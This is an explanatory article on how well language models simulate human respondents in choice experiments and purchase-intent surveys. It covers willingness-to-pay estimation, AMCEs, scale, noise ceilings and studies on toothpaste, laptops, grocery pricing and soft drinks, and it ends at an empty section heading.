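# How Well Language Models Simulate People in Surveys and Choice Experiments

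## Choice experiments and how a language model answers them

A choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features. Market researchers, who usually call the method conjoint analysis, have used it since the 1970s to estimate what buyers would pay for a feature and what they would give up to get it. Health economists apply the same method to treatments, and political scientists apply it to candidates and policies. In recent years researchers have also given these surveys to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model instructed to answer a survey as a person would is called a synthetic respondent. Synthetic respondents are cheap and do not get tired, but their answers are useful only to the extent that they resemble the ones people would have given.

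A traveller booking a hotel in Hong Kong might be asked to choose between two rooms. Room A is on the 10th floor, faces the city, allows free cancellation until the day before and costs HK$1,600 a night. Room B is on the 26th floor, faces the harbour, includes access to a club lounge, allows no refund and costs HK$2,400 a night. The traveller picks one and then sees another pair. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 choices of this kind. The rooms vary in seven attributes: floor, view, cancellation terms, lounge access, price, minibar contents and the loan of a smartphone. Each attribute has a few possible values, or levels (three floors, five prices), which makes 480 different rooms.

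A traveller who chooses room B may want the view, the lounge or the height, and the analyst can't tell which from a single choice. But the survey varies the attributes independently, so over many choices harbour views appear in cheap and expensive rooms, with and without the lounge, and the analyst can work out how much each level contributes to the choice. No respondent has to compare every possible pair. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) explains that designers normally select a subset of combinations that still allows precise estimates. Political scientists more often draw the levels at random.

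### From choices to willingness to pay

Economists usually analyse the answers with a random utility model. It gives every option a score, its utility, and assumes that the chooser takes the option with the highest score. Part of the score comes from the attributes: each level adds or subtracts a fixed weight, and the weights add up to a total, V. The rest is a random term, which stands for everything that affected the choice and does not appear in the survey. If the random terms are independent and follow an extreme value distribution (a somewhat lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing A over B follows the logit formula:

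P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Only the gap between the two totals matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The economist Daniel McFadden, who turned the idea into a practical method, recalls in Access Magazine that it drew on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. (The same formula underlies reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.)

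The analyst looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Willingness to pay then follows from a simple question: what price increase would exactly cancel the benefit of the feature? It is the increase at which the feature's weight and the price weight times the increase add up to zero, so

willingness to pay = −(attribute weight) / (price weight)

Suppose a survey about lunch boxes gives a price weight of −0.5 per dollar and a weight of 1.0 for a leakproof lid. The lid is worth 1.0 / 0.5 = $2. If it adds $1 to the price, the gap between the two boxes is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and 62% of people choose the box with the lid. If both weights double, the lid is still worth $2, but the gap grows to 1.0 and 73% choose it.

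| Extra price of the lid | Weights 1.0 and −0.5 | Both weights doubled | Both weights times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 88% | over 99% |
| $1 | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| $2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $3 | 38% | 27% | 1% |

All three columns describe buyers who would pay $2. A simulator can therefore get the trade-off exactly right and still mislead a manufacturer about how many boxes will sell at a $3 premium.

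The columns differ by a multiplier called the scale. Hess and Train (2017) explain its origin in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. Utility has no units, so shrinking the random term by some factor is the same as enlarging every weight by that factor. The more a person's choices depend on matters outside the survey, the smaller their weights are and the more erratic their choices look. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights, so the factor cancels and does not affect it.

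Language models differ greatly in scale, or how strictly their choices follow their weights. Reusens and colleagues fitted the logit formula to the hotel choices of three models, after adjusting the attributes to a common spread. The price weight was −1.17 for Llama 3.3 70B, −3.12 for GPT-4o and −13.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, an elevenfold range. The implied value of lounge access varied only by a factor of about two, from HK$849 to HK$1,874, so the models differed far more in scale than in how they valued the lounge. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. No finite weights fit perfectly predictable choices, so the researchers could not estimate a willingness to pay.

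The ratio also becomes unreliable when price hardly matters, because dividing by a price weight near zero gives a very large number. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that the user's company was paying for everything, the estimate for lounge access rose to HK$92,562, in a survey where no room cost more than HK$3,200. That figure reflects a price weight close to zero rather than an intense liking for lounges. Carson (2019) shows that the ratio's standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, is undefined, because the estimate of the price weight always leaves some chance that the true weight is arbitrarily close to zero.

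### The average marginal component effect

Many political choice experiments have no price to divide by. They usually measure the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014 in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. The AMCE is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its attributes switches from one level to another. In the paper's example, voters choose a rich candidate with some probability, and they may choose a poor candidate with a different probability, even if the two have the same religion, age and profession and face the same opponent. The AMCE of wealth is the average of that difference over all combinations of the other attributes, including the opponent's. No voter sees every combination, but because attributes are assigned at random, comparing averages is enough to estimate the AMCE.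 In the paper's candidate experiment, 311 people each judged six pairs of candidates.

This calculation assumes nothing about how people decide. They may add up weights, or look at one attribute and ignore the rest. But the AMCE depends on which other levels the survey includes and how often they appear. It also depends on scale. If each lunch box in the earlier example costs $4 or $5 and has the lid or not, with equal odds, the AMCE of the lid is 23 percentage points under the original weights. Doubling both weights raises it to 36 points, though the lid is still worth $2. A synthetic sample that shares people's trade-offs but applies them more consistently will therefore produce AMCEs that are too large.

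Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that the AMCE combines the direction of a preference with its intensity, so a positive value does not show that most voters prefer the level in question. Most voters are right-handed and might, all else equal, prefer a right-handed candidate, but the AMCE of handedness would still be close to zero because hardly anyone would let it decide their vote. The AMCE of being female is also not the probability that a woman beats a man, since the randomly drawn opponent may be a woman too.

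### Differences between people

The plain logit formula gives everyone the same weights, whereas mixed logit gives each person their own set, drawn from a distribution across the population. The predicted share of people choosing an option is then the average of the logit formula over that distribution. The analyst estimates the distribution, including its spread and the correlations between weights. In an example from Hess and Train, anglers who care more than most about the stock of fish at a site also tend to care more about the scenery.

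Average choices can hide such differences almost completely. Suppose half of lunch box buyers place no value on the lid and the other half value it at $4, with a price weight of −0.5 for all. At a $1 premium, 60% choose the lid, compared with 62% in the population where everyone values it at $2. At a $3 premium, 40% and 38% choose it. A simulator built on either population would pass a test on overall shares, but the two would lead a seller to opposite decisions about whether to offer one model or two. Researchers can tell the populations apart by looking at the series of choices each person makes.

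Even with mixed logit, an analyst cannot tell whether one person's weights are all larger than another's because of stronger tastes or more consistent answers (a larger "scale"). Hess and Train show that no model separates the two, although many published papers had claimed to do so. So if human weights vary more than those of synthetic respondents, the analyst cannot tell how much of the extra variation is taste. Ratios of weights, such as willingness to pay, are safer to compare, because scale multiplies all of one person's weights alike and cannot by itself make two people's ratios differ.

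### Errors in the human answers

The human surveys used as the standard have faults too. In most of them, people don't pay for what they choose, and they may spend imaginary money more freely than their own. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong external validity, meaning that the results carry over beyond the survey, but that research comes from politics and may not apply to prices in shops. A synthetic sample that matches a survey of hypothetical choices reproduces what people say they would do, including any exaggeration.

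Long surveys may also tire people. Brauner repeats the practical advice that fatigue rises sharply beyond six attributes, and notes that some respondents look at only one or two attributes. Clayton and colleagues cite experiments in which adding attributes and tasks increased the burden only a little, so the advice is probably cautious. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design with about twelve choices per person, recommends comparing the AMCEs from the first six choices with those from the last six as a simple check for fatigue.

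Noise in people's answers is the larger problem. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political studies, in surveys with 9,472 respondents in total, and showed people the same task twice, moments apart. People chose the same option only about 75% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. Studies in other fields also found inconsistency. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* offered two services and an opt-out, and found that 57.9% of repeated choices matched the original. *Experience and rationality under risk* found that 70.8% matched when people were close to indifferent between the options, and so had the least reason to be consistent.

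Clayton and colleagues describe the noise as swapping, where a respondent has some probability of reporting the opposite of their real preference. If that probability is the same for every answer and the swaps are independent, a repeat rate of 75% implies that about 15% of answers are swapped. Swapping at that rate shrinks every AMCE to about 70% of its true size. A simulator with exactly the right preferences and no noise would then show effects about 40% larger than those in the human survey, and a careless reader would mistake the difference for an error in the simulator. The error rate can also vary with the attributes shown, and Clayton and colleagues warn that correcting for it sometimes weakens a result or reverses its sign.

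Researchers also use the repeat rate to judge how well a simulator predicts individuals. They call it the test-retest ceiling, because nobody should expect a simulator to match a person's answers better than the person does. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults the same questions two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people repeated their answers 79.5% of the time.

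A simulator can reach a large share of the ceiling without using any information about the individual. In Park and colleagues' data, giving every person the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which is already three quarters of the ceiling. A simulator can also exceed the ceiling. Under the swapping model above, a simulator that always gave each person's real preference would match 85% of recorded choices, while people would match their own choices only 75% of the time because both of their answers contain noise.

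### Putting the question to a model

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The prompt in the hotel study describes the model as an assistant to a user who relies on it for all decisions. It presents the two rooms as scenarios A and B and requires a reply of only "A" or "B", so the model gives its choice in a single token.

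A setting called temperature controls how random that token is. The software divides the scores by the temperature and then applies the logit formula to them. Halving the temperature doubles every gap between scores, just as doubling the weights did for the lunch boxes, so in principle adjusting the temperature changes the scale without changing the trade-offs. At temperature 0, the model returns the letter with the highest score.

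In practice, temperature seems to matter less than this suggests. Reusens and colleagues repeated the hotel survey ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and got broadly the same values as at 0. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on several political choice experiments and found that the choice of model affected the results far more than the temperature did. Both findings would follow if the models put nearly all their probability on one letter before the temperature is applied.

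A researcher can let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, as many newer models do by default. We can learn little about the effect of this from the choice experiments in these two studies. Hung and colleagues avoided the more advanced models because they may carry out slow, resource-intensive deduction where people choose quickly. Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family because it does not accept a temperature of 0. Several of the remaining models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and are far behind the best systems of late 2026.

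The order of the options can also affect a model's choices. In the hotel study, the weight on being option B was −1.98 for Llama 3.3 70B, which implies that the model would pick A about 88% of the time if the two rooms were identical. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, always picked the first room. People also favour the first option to some extent, and Hainmueller and colleagues propose checks for this in human surveys. With a model, researchers can correct for it by asking every question again with the options swapped and averaging the two sets of results.

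A persona is the description of a person that the researcher puts in the prompt. Some personas are invented types, such as the student and the business traveller above. Hung and colleagues copied theirs from real respondents, creating one synthetic respondent for each human and showing it the same pairs of profiles the human saw. Park and colleagues compared prompts that contained demographic facts, a short self-description, a person's survey answers or the transcript of a two-hour interview. A synthetic respondent built from one real person's answers or interview is often called a digital twin.

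Repeated sampling cannot replace any of these. A thousand answers to one prompt are like one respondent's answers to a question asked a thousand times, so their spread measures the model's randomness rather than differences between people. Because a single model with a single prompt is not a population, Reusens and colleagues chose plain logit over mixed logit.

A model told to answer as a 60-year-old farmer makes a prediction about farmers, which can be wrong. When a model has no persona and chooses for itself, or for a user it knows nothing about, its choices show its default behaviour. Reusens and colleagues therefore use human values as a reference for reading their results and do not treat departures from them as errors. Someone building a travel assistant needs to study this default behaviour, while market researchers care about it mainly because a persona with little detail may leave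 much of it unchanged.

The current wave of simulation studies goes back to two papers from 2023. Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with the participants' own, a procedure they called silicon sampling. Horton ran well-known behavioural economics experiments on language models, sometimes after assigning them a political outlook or a concern for fairness, and named the simulated subject *Homo silicus*. Both papers reported encouraging similarities to human results. Choice experiments received less attention at first, and Hung and colleagues argue that success in simpler surveys does not guarantee success in choice experiments.

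### A ladder of fidelity claims

"The model matches people" can mean several things, and Hung and colleagues argue that the evidence needed depends on the claim. The table lists the possible claims roughly from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What has to match the human survey | In the lunch box survey |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The sign of each effect | People like the lid and dislike a higher price |
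| Ranking | The order of the effects | The lid matters more than the colour |
| Trade-off | Ratios of weights, including willingness to pay | The lid is worth $2 |
| Size | AMCEs and choice shares | At a $1 premium, 62% choose the lid |
| Group differences | The estimates for each group and the spread within it | Parents would pay $3 and other buyers $1 |
| Individual choice | What one person picks in one task | This parent takes the box with the lid |

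Success on an easier test is weak evidence of success on a harder one. The direction of an effect is the easiest to get right, since random guessing would give the correct sign half the time and common sense supplies many of the rest. Contamination also helps most on the easier tests, because a model trained on the published study may recall which effects were positive. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the agreement they found on overall results as an upper bound.

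The rungs are not a strict sequence, however. The two populations of lunch box buyers had nearly the same choice shares but quite different preferences, so a simulator can do well on size and still get the underlying preferences wrong. The thresholds also affect what a pass or a fail means. For size, Hung and colleagues require a typical error below 5 percentage points, which is lenient because the median AMCE in fifteen widely cited experiments was itself about 5 points. For individual choice, they require a score of 0.7 out of 1 on a measure close to plain accuracy. People who repeat their own choices only 75% of the time would barely reach that score, so a simulator that falls slightly short may still predict individuals fairly well.

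## Consumer surveys on product features and purchase intent

Before building a feature, companies run choice experiments mainly to learn how much buyers would pay for it. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) tested whether a language model can estimate this. They compared willingness to pay estimated from model responses with estimates from human responses, for features of toothpaste, deodorant, laptops and tablets.

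### Toothpaste, laptops and tablets

The project began with a pilot in March 2023, when Brand and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 a survey similar to one that Fong, Guo and Rao had run in September 2020. Fong, Guo and Rao had surveyed 401 people about toothpaste and 155 about deodorant, and had confirmed that their estimates agreed with real market outcomes. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, was trained too early to have seen those results. It chose between a tube of Colgate and a tube of Crest, or bought neither. Each tube cost $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99 and came with or without fluoride, which makes 36 pairs, and the model answered each pair 300 times. The logit weights were 1.647 for fluoride and −0.484 per dollar, so fluoride was worth 1.647 / 0.484 = $3.40, compared with $3.27 in the human data. According to *Using GPT for Market Research*, a set of slides by Israeli, Brand and Ngwe (2024),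 all 10,800 answers cost $3 and took 35 minutes.

The close match depended on how the researchers measured willingness to pay. Asking the model directly how much more it would pay for fluoride gave a median of $1.00, and comparing demand for toothpaste with and without fluoride at various prices gave about $1.19. Brand and colleagues judged both methods inferior and kept the choice experiment. For deodorant, though, the choice experiment was less accurate than the comparison of demand curves. It implied that buyers would pay $0.91 to avoid aluminium, less than half the human figure of $1.97, while the demand curves gave $1.26.

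For the main tests, Brand and colleagues ran five surveys in April 2024, each with about 300 American adults from the online panel Prolific. Two surveys were about toothpaste, two about laptops and one about tablets. The second toothpaste survey added pancake and cucumber flavours, and the second laptop survey added a built-in projector, to test features with little or no history on the market. Each person saw 12 pairs of products, picked one from each pair and then said whether they would buy it.

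The researchers queried GPT-3.5 Turbo between April and July 2024. The prompt told the model that it was a customer randomly selected for an interview while shopping. It then listed two products with their brand, price and other attributes, mentioned the option of buying nothing, and asked what the customer had bought. The model answered in free text at a temperature of 1, and a script extracted the choice. The model judged every possible pair of products, usually 150 times each, whereas a person can judge only a dozen pairs. The researchers varied the order of the products because the model tended to choose the first one listed. Small changes in wording also affected how often the model declined to buy. "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?" produced almost no refusals, whereas "Did you purchase a laptop? If so, which one?" produced many more.

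The table compares the model's willingness to pay with people's. The first two rows come from the pilot and the rest from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For laptops, the human column lists the figure for men first, then the figure for women.

| Feature | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoride in toothpaste (pilot) | $3.27 | $3.40 |
| Aluminium in deodorant (pilot) | −$1.97 | −$0.91 |
| Fluoride, first toothpaste survey | $2.60 | $8.20 |
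| Fluoride, second toothpaste survey | $2.90 | $9.30 |
| Cinnamon or strawberry flavour instead of mint | negative | negative |
| Cucumber flavour instead of mint | negative | positive |
| Pancake flavour instead of mint | about −$7.00 | positive |
| Laptop: one more gigabyte of memory (RAM) | $20, $18 | $14.50 |
| Laptop: one more gigabyte of storage | $0.47, $0.64 | $0.48 |
| Laptop: one more inch of screen | $65, $66 | −$12 |
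| Laptop: MacBook instead of Surface | −$50, $249 | −$103 |
| Laptop: built-in projector | $288, $351 | $1,074 |
| Tablet: iPad instead of Surface | positive | positive, within $50 of people |
| Tablet: memory, storage and screen size | positive | 70% to 312% higher than people |

The model did well on laptop memory and storage, where more is plainly better and shops publish the prices. It did worse on features that are a matter of taste. The survey offered only 13-inch and 15-inch laptop screens, and the model's answers favoured the smaller one. A further test showed that 13 inches was the size they favoured most. The answers also favoured pancake-flavoured toothpaste, the flavour that people disliked most. This was apparently because the flavour was new, since the model chose not to buy more often when neither tube had one of the new flavours.

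The design of the survey changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's trade-offs much more than it changed people's. People gave fluoride a similar value in all three surveys. The model valued it at $4.42 in a repeat of the pilot, and at $8.20 once the survey included flavours and pairs of the same brand, although no tube cost more than $2.99.

Collecting more answers does not help with errors of this kind. The survey of laptops with projectors took about 3.5 million queries and cost about $500. The full set of answers gives a value of $1,074 for the projector, which is about three times too high, and a random 1% of the answers gives almost the same value, $1,075.

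Brand and colleagues repeated the first laptop survey with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The two OpenAI models came closest to people. The smaller Llama model undervalued most features, and the Claude models greatly overvalued the MacBook brand. GPT-4o also valued the projector at about $333, close to the human figure, without any extra data, so a better model can evidently remove a large error. But all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

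### Fine-tuning on earlier surveys

Companies planning a new survey often have old ones on similar products. Brand and colleagues used their own earlier surveys to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. They turned each human choice into one example, with the two products as the prompt and the person's decision as the correct reply. A survey of 300 people making 12 choices each yields 3,600 examples.

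Training the model on the ordinary toothpaste survey before asking it about the new flavours lowered its value for fluoride to roughly the human level and turned its values for cucumber and pancake from positive to negative. The cucumber estimate came within 30% of the human one. The pancake estimate was −$2.40, against about −$7.00 for people, but still low enough to warn a manufacturer. After training on ordinary laptops, the model's value for the projector fell from $1,074 to very near the human figure, and its answers no longer favoured the Surface over the MacBook, but its value for larger screens did not improve.

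This is encouraging, but it rests on only three new features. Respondents in the ordinary toothpaste survey chose among mint, cinnamon and strawberry, and on average they disliked both alternatives to mint. The model may have learned only that people dislike any flavour other than mint, which is also true of cucumber and pancake. The projector estimates became much less accurate when the researchers added each person's income and gender to the training examples. The model's estimates for different groups fell to between $169 and $196, well below the $288 and $351 that men and women gave.

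Fine-tuning did not carry over to a new type of product. After training on laptops, the model's values for the brand, memory and storage of tablets moved further from the human ones, and its value for a larger screen changed to the wrong sign. Brand and colleagues suggest that the different feature ranges may be the cause, since the tablets had no more memory than the lowest amount in the laptops.

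Fine-tuning also failed to recover differences between customers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerated them. People earning under $50,000 valued a gigabyte of laptop memory at $17.80 and people earning over $150,000 valued it at $19.40, but the model gave −$4.40 and $99.60. When the prompt described a low income, 95% of the model's responses were refusals to buy, while about half of people refused at either income level. For the richest group, the model's price weight was positive, meaning that a higher price made a purchase more likely, so the usual ratio no longer measures willingness to pay. After fine-tuning on examples that included income and gender, the model gave nearly the same values for different groups. In the second laptop survey, men valued the MacBook brand at −$50 and women at $249, but the fine-tuned model gave $45 and $57. Brand and colleagues conclude that a company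 interested in particular segments might need to train a separate model for each.

### How the authors' conclusion changed

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) have become more cautious over time. In slides from May 2024, Israeli and colleagues described GPT as, at a minimum, a realistic simulator of consumer choice. The paper's October 2025 abstract still called the estimates "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the abstract of the version on SSRN, a repository for working papers, last revised on 30 April 2026, they describe the estimates as sometimes comparable to human ones but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed". They recommend using language models to supplement human studies, not replace them, and promise reliable gains from fine-tuning only where a company already has survey data from the same product category and population.

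The October 2025 text already contained much of the evidence for the harsher wording, including the wrong signs for screen size, the MacBook and the new flavours. The current abstract describes those results more accurately than the previous one. Other researchers have worked on methods for combining human and simulated answers. *Large Language Models for Market Research*, for example, uses human answers to statistically correct the simulated ones.

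### When a higher price implies other changes

All of these estimates depend on the price weight, and a model may not react to price the way a person in an experiment does. When researchers randomize the prices people see, nothing else about the shopper or the shop changes with the price. But when a prompt leaves out details about the shop or the synthetic respondent's shopping history, the model fills them in. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that the details it fills in change with the price.

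In one study, researchers varied the prices of 40 grocery products, from ramen to paper towels, between zero and twice the usual level, and had GPT-4o mini complete statements about the shopping situation at each price. As the price rose, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. These answers are sensible, because such things do move together in real shops, but they spoil the experiment. An $8 box of cereal does not look expensive if the model fills in similar prices for the last purchase and for rival brands.

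Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy each product, and put the same questions to a representative sample of Americans, 991 of whom passed the attention checks. People were less willing to buy as the price rose. The model's demand curve was shaped like an upside-down U, so over part of the range a higher price made a purchase more likely. The shape remained when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops. The expiry dates suggest one possible reason, since a very low price may imply that the food is about to spoil.

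A prompt that gives a price and asks for a decision can mean two things:

P(purchase | do(price = p)) or P(purchase | price = p)

The probability of a purchase when an experimenter sets the price to p can differ from the probability across all occasions when the price happens to be p, because other conditions usually vary with the price. A company considering a price rise needs the first probability, but the text used to train a model mostly describes the second. Gui and Toubia point out that no model, however capable, can give both probabilities correctly from the same prompt. They infer that better models will not solve the problem. This goes a little too far, because a researcher needs only one of the answers, and a better model might learn to assume that a survey question refers to an experiment.

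An obvious remedy is to give the model more detail. Adding an age, an income and a household to the personas improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. Gui and Toubia then fixed the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola at $8.26. The simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Mentioning the competitor's price had made them decide only by comparing the two prices, whereas real shoppers often don't know the competitor's price and care about other things as well.

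Longer personas had a similar problem. With 14 demographic facts in the prompt, the model's purchase rates differed from those of a human panel by 23 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 10 points, but the error rose to about 19 points as the researchers added measures of risk aversion, numeracy, personality and so on. They suspect that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. Because they added the measures in one fixed order, the test can't show whether the error rose because there were more facts or because the added facts were irrelevant.

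As a remedy, they recommend telling the model about the experiment. The new prompt explains that a survey draws the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and does not know it was drawn at random. This improved the predictions of every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still far too large for setting a price. The new prompt also asks the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behavior rather than as a customer, so the change of role may account for some of the gain.

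The remedy costs almost nothing, but it gives up blinding, the practice of hiding an experiment's design from its participants. Researchers blind people so that they behave naturally instead of trying to produce the result they think the researcher wants. Gui and Toubia accept this drawback because they consider the confusion over prices the bigger problem.

Fine-tuning reduced the error far more. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, for example on household supplies after training on food and drink. The error fell to 13 points, and to 11 when both the training and the test prompts described the experiment. The description helped most when the training data also included an unrelated set of Amazon purchases, which contains no cases where people decided not to buy. With those purchases included, the error was 23 points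 without the description and 12 with it.

Gui and Toubia succeeded with new product groups, while Brand and colleagues failed with tablets, but the two studies measured different things. Gui and Toubia trained on dozens of products and measured how often people buy at a given price, whereas Brand and colleagues trained on one product and measured the value of separate features. Even in Brand and colleagues' study, training on laptops brought the simulated share of people who refuse to buy a tablet closer to the human share. A model can apparently transfer a general reluctance to buy more easily than trade-offs between features.

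### From free text to a five-point rating

Before testing features and prices, companies often show people a description of a possible product and ask how likely they are to buy it, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Language models answer badly when they have to give a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers, who work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human responses.

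Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, lets the model answer in words and calculates the number afterwards. The model receives one real participant's demographic details and an image of the product description. When asked how likely it is to buy the product, it writes a short reply, for example that it probably would because the product is easy to use and not too expensive. A second model converts the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The researchers also wrote five anchor statements, one for each rating, ranging from very unlikely to buy the product to very likely. They compare the reply's embedding with each anchor's by cosine similarity, which is higher when the two embeddings point in more similar directions.

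All five similarities tend to be close together, because all the sentences are about buying something. The method therefore subtracts the lowest similarity from each and divides by the total:

share of rating r = (s_r − s_min) / (sum of s_k − s_min over all five ratings)

Here s_r is the similarity between the reply and the anchor for rating r. The following numbers are invented.

| Rating | Similarity to anchor | After subtracting the lowest | Share |
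|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 30% |

This reply counts as 45% of a 4, 30% of a 5 and so on, for an average rating of 4.0. Maier and colleagues repeat the calculation with six sets of anchors and average the results. They then average over all synthetic respondents to get the distribution of ratings for the product.

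GPT-4o's similarity to the human distributions rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with this method, on a scale where 1 means identical. Part of this improvement arises because the method spreads each reply over several ratings, which would produce a varied distribution even if every synthetic respondent wrote the same sentence. The higher similarity therefore does not show that the model reproduces differences between people.

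### What 90% of test-retest reliability means

The best-known result of Maier and colleagues' study is that synthetic respondents reach 90% of human test-retest reliability, although nobody answered the same question twice. The researchers randomly split each survey's participants into two halves, calculated each half's average rating of the product, and correlated the two sets of averages across the 57 products. They then correlated one human half's averages with those of an equally large synthetic sample, and divided this correlation by the first. They repeated this for 2,000 random splits. The resulting 90% measures how well the model orders products by average appeal, and does not show whether it can predict any one person's answer.

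Scores can exceed 100% because the human averages are noisy too. If the two human halves correlated at 0.8, a simulator that exactly predicted the true average appeal of every product would correlate at about 0.89 with either half (the square root of 0.8) and would score 112%. The raw correlation between GPT-4o's averages and the human ones was 0.72, so the model accounted for about half of the variation between products.

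Reaching 90% also does not depend on the new method. GPT-4o reached 89.6% by giving direct numerical ratings when it received the product description as text instead of an image, while semantic similarity rating with the same text reached 82.5%. The method's main contribution is therefore the realistic distribution of ratings, but these surveys are a weak test of that because people gave almost all of the products an average close to 4. A simulator can match the distributions by rating every product highly, which is roughly what happened when the researchers removed the demographic details. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then matched the human distributions even better, at 0.91, but its score for ordering the products fell from 91% to 16%.

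The anchors are another reason for doubt, because Maier and colleagues adjusted them by hand on the same 57 surveys and acknowledge that they do not know how well the anchors would work on others. Their comparison with a conventional machine learning model is a fairer test of skill. They trained that model on half of the surveys, using participants' demographics and a few facts about each product. It scored 65% on the other half, against 88% for GPT-4o, so the language model clearly gets useful information from the product descriptions.

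These results don't show that the model can predict sales, because its ratings were compared only with people's stated intentions. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings. If every synthetic rating fell by a full point, the correlation would stay the same, but a sales forecast based on those ratings would change greatly. The model exaggerated differences between products, with average ratings about two to three times as spread out as the human ones. Maier and colleagues point out that a product description on a screen leaves out the shelf, advertising and household budget that surround a real purchase.

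### A test with soft drinks

*Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026), by researchers in Nuremberg, tested semantic similarity rating on existing brands and got a less favourable result. The study asked 461 Americans who regularly buy soft drinks which of eight brands they knew, which they would consider and which they bought. Four brands were famous, such as Coca-Cola and Sprite, and four were much less well known, such as Moxie and Orangina. GPT-4o then answered the same questions once for each participant. The paper calls these synthetic respondents digital twins, although the prompts contained only demographic facts and none of the person's own answers.

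The model correctly favored famous brands over obscure ones, but it chose them far too often. Its choices matched those of the real participants about 79% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple rule, such as always choosing Coca-Cola and never Moxie, would have done. On a seven-point scale, the model's direct ratings of the brands differed from people's by 1.2 points on average, mostly because they were too positive. They also varied less than the human ratings.

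Semantic similarity rating produced more varied ratings, but they still varied less than people's and remained too high. Unlike in the original method, Kaiser and colleagues had the model write the anchor statements and gave each reply the single closest rating instead of spreading it over several. This probably explains some of the missing variety. GPT-4o's ratings were slightly lower than people's in the toothpaste maker's surveys, averaging about 3.8 against 4.0, but higher than people's for soft drinks. A company therefore cannot correct synthetic ratings by subtracting a fixed amount estimated from another category.

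### Reasons and real purchases

Maier and colleagues also see value in the models' written replies, which explain at length what is good or bad about a product, while people often write little more than "It's good". Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, checked whether such explanations resemble those of real customers. They showed 94 Indian women three sunscreens and asked for a rating and a reason. They then coded each reason as for or against the product on seven points, including price, safety and trust in the claims. The human reasons considerably improved predictions of how much each woman wanted to buy the product. The models' reasons were fluent, but often repeated the product description without identifying what had attracted or deterred the person. A correct rating with the wrong reason can still mislead a company, because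 a sunscreen that costs too much needs a different remedy from one that customers don't trust. The study is small, and the women wrote their reasons after giving the rating, so some may be later justifications.

Newer work has started to use purchase records instead of stated intentions. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) describes a test in which researchers write personas from the first 39 weeks of a household's shopping and compare the synthetic purchases with what the household bought in the rest of the year. The test also draws shopping baskets from past purchase rates without a language model, to show whether the model adds anything to the household's records. *TwinStore* (2026) places synthetic shoppers in a simulated shop and also checks them against real purchases. It aims only to narrow down the options that a retailer then tests with real customers.

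## GPT-5.4 choosing between life stories

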